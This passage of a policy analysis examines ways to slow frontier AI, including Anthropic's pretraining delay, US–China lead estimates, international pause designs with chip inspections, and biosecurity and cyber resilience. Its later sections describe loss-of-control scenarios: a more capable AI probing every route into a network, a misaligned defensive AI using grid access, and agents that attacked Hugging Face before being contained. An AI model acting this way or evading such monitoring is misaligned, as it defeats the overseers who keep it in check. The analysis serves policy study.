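Because most of Anthropic's research continues, the delay to pretraining may achieve little. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, that research would be automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei argues that the six weeks are substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

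Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The company had told investors in October, before its stock market listing, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. The delay didn't obviously hurt the company. Its shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

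How Anthropic uses the time matters most. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving more than 100 others. Diario TI reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That total is an imperfect measure of progress, because a few serious flaws could matter more than thousands of trivial ones. Progress on alignment is even harder to measure.

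When safety measures are voluntary, companies also can't be sure what their competitors are doing. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers have comparable standards. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, but says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), Altman had argued in September that companies should first do what they could on their own. A law could set common standards for American developers, though not for Chinese ones.

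### Whether China would take the lead

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis concluded that the United States could slow AI development considerably without losing its lead over China. It tested the common expectation that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will continue at the same speed and overtake them. The analysis estimates that China is about six to seven months behind now, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely after American developers.

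The smaller figure relies mainly on Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is about two months longer.

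The larger figure adds the benefit that Chinese companies get from being second. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets them make up about half of the 13-month lead that American computing power should produce, or about six and a half months. Adding this to Epoch's seven months gives 13 and a half. The evidence for the distillation estimate is limited and includes DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

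Besides distilling the leader's models, a company that is a few months behind can buy training data much more cheaply, copy published techniques and avoid methods that have already failed. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If the leader slows down, the follower loses some of that help. Lifland and colleagues similarly argue that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill or steal.

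The more Chinese progress relies on American progress, the less an American slowdown shrinks the American lead. Suppose American companies have a seven-month lead and work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of normal progress. If Chinese companies make a full 12 months' worth, the lead falls to one month. If half of their progress comes from following the Americans, they make nine months' worth and the lead falls to four months. If all of it does, the lead stays at seven months.

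A stricter rule would also shorten the American lead more. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each halving of American computing power would take about three months off the 13-month lead. A rule that cut research computing tenfold, as the 70% and 25% minimums might, would take off almost 11 months. The lead would probably shrink by less than that because Chinese companies would also have less to copy, but a government worried about China would still have reason to start with lower minimums.

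Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, China should fall further behind, which would give the United States more room to slow down. But an American slowdown would then hold China back less, because Chinese companies would already be relying less on American models. ChinaTalk warns that resellers still offer access to Claude, and that a model's actions while coding remain visible even when the developer hides its reasoning. That visibility matters because coding is where China seems to have caught up most, and AI research is mostly software work.

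None of these estimates accounts for how the Chinese government might respond, for example by pooling the country's chips in one project. Amodei proposes combining a slowdown with chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Even if ChinaTalk is right, the lead limits how much time one country can gain by slowing down. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the current lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause US AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Representative Greg Casar also thinks slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful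 for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

### Delaying release without slowing development

A government could instead make companies hold back finished models for longer while testers examine them. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. Delaying releases is the easier choice for a government that fears losing the lead. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change.

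A release delay works best against misuse. During the delay, software companies can repair flaws that the model finds before criminals get access to the model. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a significant part of its lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches.

A release delay does much less to prevent loss of control, which could begin inside the company before the model is released. The company's researchers could use the unreleased model to build its successor, and the public would know less about how far AI had advanced. A waiting period has nearly the opposite effect, because the company can sell the model immediately but can't use it for capability research. A legislator worried about both misuse and loss of control would need both rules.

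### A sudden jump when limits end

A slowdown could also cause delayed progress to arrive all at once when it ends. Companies might keep buying chips during a pause, and their researchers would keep having ideas. Suppose that each year computing power doubles and training becomes three times as efficient. After a one-year pause, the first new model could be trained with the equivalent of six times as much compute as the last one. That model would come no sooner than it would have without the pause, but developers would have skipped the smaller steps in between, in which testers might have noticed a dangerous tendency while the model was still too weak to do much harm.

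Lifland's estimates suggest that this is a serious problem for narrow limits. Anthropic's six-week delay gains only two or three days in his model, presumably because the company keeps improving its methods and recovers most of the lost time once pretraining starts. A waiting period stores up less progress, because it slows the use of each model to build the next. Limits on research computing should also store up less, since researchers need computing to test their ideas. A full pause in which every chip serves customers carries the largest risk of a jump, because companies would keep earning money to buy more chips and could switch them all to training the day the pause ended.

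A government could reduce the danger by lifting the limits gradually. In the example, it could bar companies from training a model with more than twice the effective compute of the last one testers approved. Reaching the sixfold level would then take three training runs instead of one. With three months of testing after each of the first two, the most capable model would arrive at least six months later than if the pause ended abruptly. Legislators would do best to set this schedule before the pause began, because by the end companies would have a lot of unused capacity and a strong incentive to lobby for lifting the limits faster.

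## An international agreement to pause

A country can slow its own developers only for about as long as its lead lasts, and doing so may not make the world safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models US–China rivalry and finds that a monthly risk cap and a waiting period for new models both make the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe, but raise global risk if the other country keeps racing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead expects Chinese developers to slow down when they have less to copy. An agreement that bound both countries would make this disagreement much less important, but each government would have to believe that the other was complying.

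### Why each side might race

Suppose the United States and China each choose between pausing and racing. The table ranks the outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed first. In the "rivalry" case, each government most wants to race while the other pauses. In the "fear" case, each is more afraid of the technology than of its rival, so it most wants both to pause.

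| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | Rivalry: 3, 3. Fear: 4, 4 | Rivalry: 1, 4. Fear: 1, 3 |
| United States races | Rivalry: 4, 1. Fear: 3, 1 | Rivalry: 2, 2. Fear: 2, 2 |

The rivalry case is a prisoner's dilemma. If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. China faces the same payoffs. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by pausing.

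The fear case swaps only the two best outcomes, which makes it a coordination problem. Each country does best by pausing if the other pauses, so neither has a reason to break a joint pause. But neither wants to pause alone, so both may keep racing even though they would prefer a joint pause. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, the United States should pause when it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same.

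If two governments both want to pause and are racing only out of fear of each other, inspections just have to reassure each that the other has stopped. Inspections also have to deter cheating if either government would rather race while the other pauses. Negotiators should prepare for this second case, because a government that planned to race alone would also claim to be afraid. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem among developers within one country. A legislature can bind all of those developers, but no legislature governs both the United States and China.

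Keeping the agreement pays if:

Chance of timely detection × loss when caught > gain from cheating

If a country would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter it, because at 25% the expected loss only equals the gain. Doubling the penalty to 80 would halve the required chance to 12.5%. But a country with an unbeatable AI system could ignore any penalty, so only detection before it has such a system counts.

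*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that as computing power grows, there is less time to react to a violation. Chips accumulate during a pause while the most advanced permitted model stays the same. Suppose a country that broke the agreement today would need 12 months to train a decisive model, and that its computing power doubles every year. After one year of the pause it would need six months, and after two years it would need three. If the other side needs four months to notice and respond, the agreement becomes unsafe after about 19 months, even if nobody has cheated. *AI breakout time* therefore proposes basing the limit on how long a violator would need to train such a model.

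### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers didn't act quickly.

No leading developer paused, and no government required them to. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Anthropic released Claude 2 in the same month, and Google released Gemini in December. At an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks, but the declaration did not limit training.

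The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" set up no inspections or penalties, so a company that kept training risked little more than criticism. It also didn't say how to measure whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4. Later proposals mostly address these gaps.

### Three designs for a pause

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario running to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, had already drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause, which works through chip design.

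| | Plan A | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Training outside audited data centres or above an agreed capability ceiling | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Frontier training, and the production of chips that can do it |
| Who inspects | Each country audits the other | A technical body under a coalition led by the United States and China | Each government verifies that the other is pausing |
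| What ends it | Enough progress on alignment, expected around 2040 | A judgment that superintelligence can be built safely | About ten years, depending partly on gains in training efficiency |
| What happens to a violator | Its rival can destroy computers added since the deal | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort | The agreement breaks down and the violator loses its future benefits |

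Plan A starts with an agreement in 2029. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can audit. From the early 2030s they raise the limit on capabilities together, while existing companies continue to train and sell models below it. In 2035 they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Copies of models at that level then spend years on alignment research inside sealed data centres, whose connections are so slow that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, China might agree because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

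Plan A allows computing power to keep growing, which would normally make it easier to break out of the agreement, so the plan makes that growth reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new computers, or each could build its new data centres in a third country, such as Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy its rival's new computers without attacking the rival's territory. A country that broke the agreement in 2036 would then be left with roughly the computing power it had when the deal began.

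The MIRI draft would stop much earlier, at 10^24 operations, which is a hundredth of California's threshold and far below what today's leading models need. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier for these chips, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The draft also restricts research, because a better algorithm could make a small cluster dangerous. MIRI's researchers concede that the agreement would give up America's lead, forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

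The hardwired pause would end the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run a trained model but lack some of the operations needed for training. Some of these chips could run only one approved model, with its weights built into the chip. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. According to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint op-ed by three of the researchers, governments could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. Because the new chips couldn't be used for training, a violator's training power would stop growing, which would remove the main cause of the shrinking reaction time.

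The plans also differ in how dangerous the models are during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory that holds its current model for 12 months. A pause at the start adds 0.028 to the lab's accumulated risk exposure but avoids 0.201 later, when more computing power lets the lab move through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk overall, because the lab spends it holding a more dangerous model. These results assume that moving faster doesn't make each step disproportionately more dangerous. If the same reasoning applies to countries, it favours MIRI's early halt over a pause in 2035, unless Plan A's sealed data centres can contain models as capable as the best human experts.

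### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. They can use sales records, customs declarations and tax returns, which already exist, although there is no shared register. Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that inspectors also track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites.

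Plan A assumes that inspectors can trace 98.5% of existing chips. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger 2026) puts the figure at more than 99.9% for the hardwired pause, which Krueger helped design. A country with two million advanced chips could hide 30,000 of them under Plan A's estimate, but only 2,000 under Krueger's. William Fithian, who also helped design the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The same run would take at least 13 to 20 months on 30,000 chips and 17 to 25 years on 2,000. But if training efficiency tripled every year, a run that started two years into the pause would take only about two to three years on 2,000 chips.

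The next step is to monitor the declared data centres. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a small group of chips is enough to answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore block large training runs while still allowing data centres to serve users, by limiting the connections between groups of chips and installing tamper-proof devices to check that nobody removes the limits. The first hardware for Plan A would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten says the technology is one or two years from being ready.

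To detect forbidden training, inspectors would have to check what the chips compute. The operator could keep a log of all work, and inspectors could rerun random samples on a trusted machine to see whether the declared model gives the same results. If 1% of the logged work is false, 29 random samples have a 25% chance of catching it, and 300 have a 95% chance. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done as claimed without revealing the data, could protect trade secrets. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying too heavily on methods that only confirm that chips are running approved models. Verifying that a training run stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Plan A would start by checking that chips run only approved models and add checks on training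 runs later.

Some models could also do forbidden research while appearing to serve customers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would scan users' prompts and models' answers for such work. Since running a model takes few chips, scanning gives high confidence only if inspectors monitor nearly every cluster that could run one.

Site visits and whistleblowers are the main ways to find what operators haven't declared. Governments have long experience with nuclear inspections, and California protects employees who report catastrophic AI risks. But no international body can inspect a data centre or receive such reports. A large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. If each of 200 insiders independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. The real figure could be much lower in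 a country that punishes informants severely or keeps the staff at a closed military site.

No single method has to be nearly perfect. Three independent methods that each had a 10% chance of catching a cheat in time would together have a 27% chance, just above the 25% required in the earlier example. Critics still have good reason to doubt the claim that such a system would require no trust. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that each country would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Each would also have to believe that the other wasn't using inspections to spy. He notes that many essential systems don't exist yet, according to Plan A's own assessment.

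### Where the governments stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about advanced AI, but they have not agreed to slow its development. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI".

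Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared test methods could eventually help inspectors decide whether a model exceeds an agreed limit.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported that Trump said the next day they had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China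 leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A treaty on superintelligence would need to define it to be enforceable.

On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He also said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, although he hadn't yet discussed this with his advisers. Such a ban would rule out placing new American computers in a third country, as Plan A proposes.

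China has been suspicious of American calls to slow down. In September Beijing described them as a hypocritical Cold War tactic, according to *עמק הסיליקון רוצה לבלום את ה-AI. טראמפ וסין מסרבים לעצור* (קאהאן, 2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a value near $1 trillion days before it called for a slowdown in June. But Chinese officials have also visited the country's developers to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to Lee and Hedlin in Delo. Such limits wouldn't pause training, but the discussions show that Beijing is willing to consider restricting its own companies.

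Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a plan for verifying a pause. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare one. Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss this in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

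### Hidden projects and better algorithms

A government could hide some chips and use them to build a dangerous system. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China hid 1.5% of its computing power, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so its hidden share would be small compared with the hardware used to train the leading American models.

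Better algorithms weaken that reply, because they make each hidden chip more useful. A developer may also be able to replace training with more computing at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses much more computing on each answer. A ban on large training runs would then miss the second design, and approved models could also become more capable if people ran them with more computing.

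A critic in the discussion under *AI 2040* thinks researchers who can publish freely will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so he would restrict what they may publish. Another participant estimates that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case controlling chips would slow most of it. Secrecy also carries a risk, because if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

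Inspecting known chips can't rule out research in secret data centres. A pause therefore delays advanced AI for a limited time, and how long depends on whether governments can slow research as well as training.

### Power in the hands of the enforcers

An agency that could shut down any data centre in the world would have enormous power. Plan A avoids a single global regulator by having each country regulate its own companies while others verify the results. The United States and China would still jointly control nearly all advanced chips, and other countries would join as observers with little influence. Around 2040, governments would give the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons to AI systems they believed to be aligned. That would prevent a human leader from launching them on impulse, but if governments were wrong about the systems' alignment, the mistake could be irreversible.

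The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their draft creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the status quo creates more. The hardwired pause could also let the companies that own approved models charge monopoly prices, because nobody would be allowed to train a better one. Its designers say governments would have to regulate those companies.

### A pause that never ends

Officials might never agree that the danger has passed. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will adopt restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Krueger calls for an indefinite moratorium, although the chip plan he co-wrote aims for about ten years.

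Plan A is designed around the opposite fear, that the agreement will collapse too soon. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years. A fixed end date would reassure people who fear a permanent ban, but developers would also know when to have their next training run ready. A treaty could instead expire after ten years unless both governments voted to renew it, and if they didn't, the capability ceiling would rise in steps.

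### The benefits of AI forgone

A pause could delay cures and other advances that save lives. All three designs would let people keep using existing models, and Reed Albergotti argues in Semafor that present capabilities are enough for years of innovation and growth. Plan A would allow much more, since companies could keep improving models until 2035. The losses would be largest under the MIRI draft, whose limit is far below what today's best models need.

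Advanced AI might also prevent other existential disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, and a pause would delay that protection. Suppose a pause treaty in force has a benefit of 2.28 percentage points, an invented figure, and advanced AI could remove 0.1 points of other existential risk a year. A delay of about 23 years would then cancel the treaty's benefit. If AI could remove 0.3 points a year, a delay of under eight years would be enough. The case for a long pause therefore depends on how dangerous the world is without advanced AI, as well as on how dangerous AI is.

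### Conflict over enforcement

A treaty that allows force could start a war, even though it was meant to make war less likely. Inspectors might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret training site, or a government might invent a violation as an excuse to attack. The MIRI draft puts sanctions ahead of force to limit this danger. Plan A's kill switches and foreign data centres would let a country destroy its rival's new computers without killing anyone, but that ability could tempt it to strike first in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

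The added chance of war belongs in the *s* term of the formula. If a war between the United States and China had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the treaty would have to raise the chance of such a war by about 23 percentage points to cancel out its benefit of 2.28 points. A much smaller increase could still lead to millions of deaths, so negotiators would need to agree in advance on what evidence justifies each response and how long the accused country has to answer.

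## Defences that work after dangerous AI exists

Resilience is society's ability to block, withstand and recover from harm once dangerous AI capabilities exist. Audits, licences, chip controls and treaties act on the people who build AI, whereas resilience measures make an attack harder to carry out or less deadly. A government can therefore pursue them without knowing which model is dangerous or persuading China to agree. They also protect against harm from open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

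Biology is the clearest example of such defences, because an attacker has to plan, acquire material and release a pathogen, and defenders can act at more than one of these steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checks on suppliers stop 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and that early detection and stockpiles keep half of the rest from becoming catastrophes. That leaves 30% of the original danger (0.6 × 0.5). If AI then doubled the number of capable attackers, the danger would still be only 60% of its original level.

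### Planning: the trial with laboratory novices

Language models could help most with planning, which takes expert knowledge. The best test so far is a randomised trial of 153 laboratory novices, published in 2026 by the research group Active Site. Of the novices who could ask language models from mid-2025 for help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

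If the two groups were about equal in size, four people in the AI group finished and five in the other group did. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Tacit knowledge, the manual skill that comes only with practice, may have been less of an obstacle for the novices than many people expected. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models may correct this, though users would still need to practise. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now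 coach amateur virologists*. But answering questions is easier than rescuing a beginner's failed experiment, so this doesn't prove that newer models would have changed the result. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model.

The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence about later models or about trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and might gain more from good advice.

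### Acquiring material: the US screening policy

In synthesis screening, companies that make custom DNA and RNA compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. American companies started screening voluntarily after scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). But screening costs money, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) warned that a voluntary system favours companies that skip it. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

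On 5 November the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The same rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years, which would help investigators trace an attack.

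| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Recipients of federal life-science funding, including subrecipients | Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals |
| Suppliers | Those that want to sell to these recipients | Those that serve only private customers |
| Orders | 50 nucleotides (letters of genetic code) or longer | Shorter sequences |
| Benchtop machines | New ones, which must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use | Machines already in use |

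A university that violates the new policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people it pays. The previous framework, from 2024, was also a condition of research funding, but NTI describes it as a patchwork in which suppliers vouched for themselves. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them.

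All this depends on NIST having enough money, which the policy doesn't guarantee. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and a later president can revise it.

Several biologists approve of the US policy on synthetic DNA but point to ways around it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers, as 王 reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines, and that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole sequence. Border inspections could also catch dangerous material, but US agents lack standard protocols for identifying what they seize, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

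AI also makes screening harder. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science*, which found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening software in computer tests. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies released fixes before it appeared. But future fixes will need funding, and every supplier will have to install them.

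Partial screening gives less protection than its coverage rate suggests. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% of those to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). A dangerous order placed with a random supplier would then have roughly a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). But an attacker who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid that risk by ordering from one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants suppliers and governments to disclose little about which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

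Two bills in Congress would move towards covering private buyers by requiring suppliers to screen orders (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes the Senate bill). Both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them. Even if they pass, foreign suppliers would still not be covered, and about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the two governments' AI talks, since it would place little burden on AI developers and neither country has a strong reason to oppose it. Access to the American market may also persuade some foreign companies to screen without a treaty, as Hopkins suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026).

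### After a release

If an attacker gets past screening, the outcome depends on how soon the outbreak is detected. If infections double every five days, detecting it 20 days earlier means starting the response with a sixteenth as many people infected. Hospitals usually notice a new disease only after enough patients have fallen ill, while laboratories that sequence the genetic material in sewage can look for it sooner. Countries also have to alert each other, and the International Health Regulations require governments to report serious outbreaks within set times. Mengesha offers these regulations as a model for AI emergencies.

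Stockpiles work best against threats doctors already know how to treat. After someone posted anthrax to American offices in 2001, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and five of the 22 people infected died. But anthrax rarely spreads between people, and the drugs already existed. A new virus would have no vaccine at first, so masks, clean air and hospital beds would have to limit the spread while scientists developed one. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

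These defences could reduce the risk of extinction more than they reduce deaths. A country may be unable to protect everyone from a very contagious virus, but good respirators for the people who run its power, water and food supplies could keep society functioning and allow it to recover, even if millions died.

### Cyber defence

Software has the advantage that defenders can remove a weakness before anyone attacks it. If a model is good at finding flaws, its developer can delay the release and give software makers and grid operators early access, so they can repair their systems first.

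Installing the repairs is usually the slow part. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in hospital software and engineers repair 250 a month. The repairs are ready in four months, but if installing the last ones takes another six, some hospitals remain exposed for six months after a four-month head start ends. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new software to find the flaw.

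Operators of critical systems need protection that doesn't depend on finding every flaw. A power company can separate the computers that control the grid from its office network, and a hospital can keep offline backups and practise working on paper. These steps limit the damage from an attack that nobody foresaw. Laboratories that handle pathogens need such protection too, because a cyberattack could disable their safety systems.

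### The case for putting resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make resilience their main response to AI risk. They call AI a "normal technology", comparing it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as organisations slowly changed how they worked. On this view AI remains a tool that people can control, and most of its dangers come from how people use it.

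A model often lacks the information to determine what its user intends. A salesman and a fraudster, for example, might need the same text for a persuasive email. Once the email is sent, a mail filter can detect that the sender is unknown and the link is suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong at this later stage, where the harmful act takes place.

They call the alternative nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict who may build or obtain powerful AI. They expect it to get harder to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling, so a government would have to watch more and more people. Restriction could also make society more fragile. If people all rely on a few approved models, one flaw affects everyone, and defenders have fewer tools when a dangerous model appears anyway.

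The case for these defences is strong for misuse, though slow adoption helps the attacker. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may need a year to change its systems. Delaying dangerous models would give the hospital some of the time it needs, so restrictions and resilience can support each other.

Resilience also needs funding. A company that screens its orders pays for protection that everyone shares, so companies tend to screen too little. Mengesha finds the same problem across AI safety, where the benefits of preparing for failures are spread widely but the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps spare capacity. Charities can fill part of the gap, as the OpenAI Foundation has begun to do, but maintaining screening software and hospital capacity takes money every year.

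### A system more capable than its opponents

Resilience helps least if people lose control of an AI system that is more capable than they are. Such a system could study the defences, which a virus can't do, and try more approaches than a human attacker has time for. Suppose a network has 20 independent ways in, and defenders have closed each with 95% reliability. An attacker who can try only one has a 5% chance of getting in, while a system that can try all 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20).

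Recovery would also be harder than after a pandemic, because a hostile AI system, unlike a virus, could interfere with rebuilding and keep attacking the people trying to shut it down. Defenders would probably use AI themselves. If they gave it broad access to power grids and networks and it turned out to be misaligned, it would already have the access it needed to do damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that AI will leave people so far behind. They expect operators to keep control by limiting what a system may access, monitoring it and using other AI tools to check its work. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports each side, because the agents hadn't escaped OpenAI's control for good, but the company moved to contain them only a week after the attack ended. Better evidence would come from exercises in which defenders using the previous generation of models try to contain the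 newest one. If the defenders usually failed, resilience would deserve much less weight as a defence against loss of control.

Mengesha wants far more investment in resilience, though he accepts that prevention still comes first for existential risk. He argues that the next dollar would do the most good in resilience, because prevention already gets most of the attention and could fail even if it were 99% reliable.

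| Pathway | Most useful defences | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a known pathogen | Screening, vaccines and drugs | Well, if all suppliers screen |
| Attack with a new pathogen | Early detection, masks and hospital capacity | Partly |
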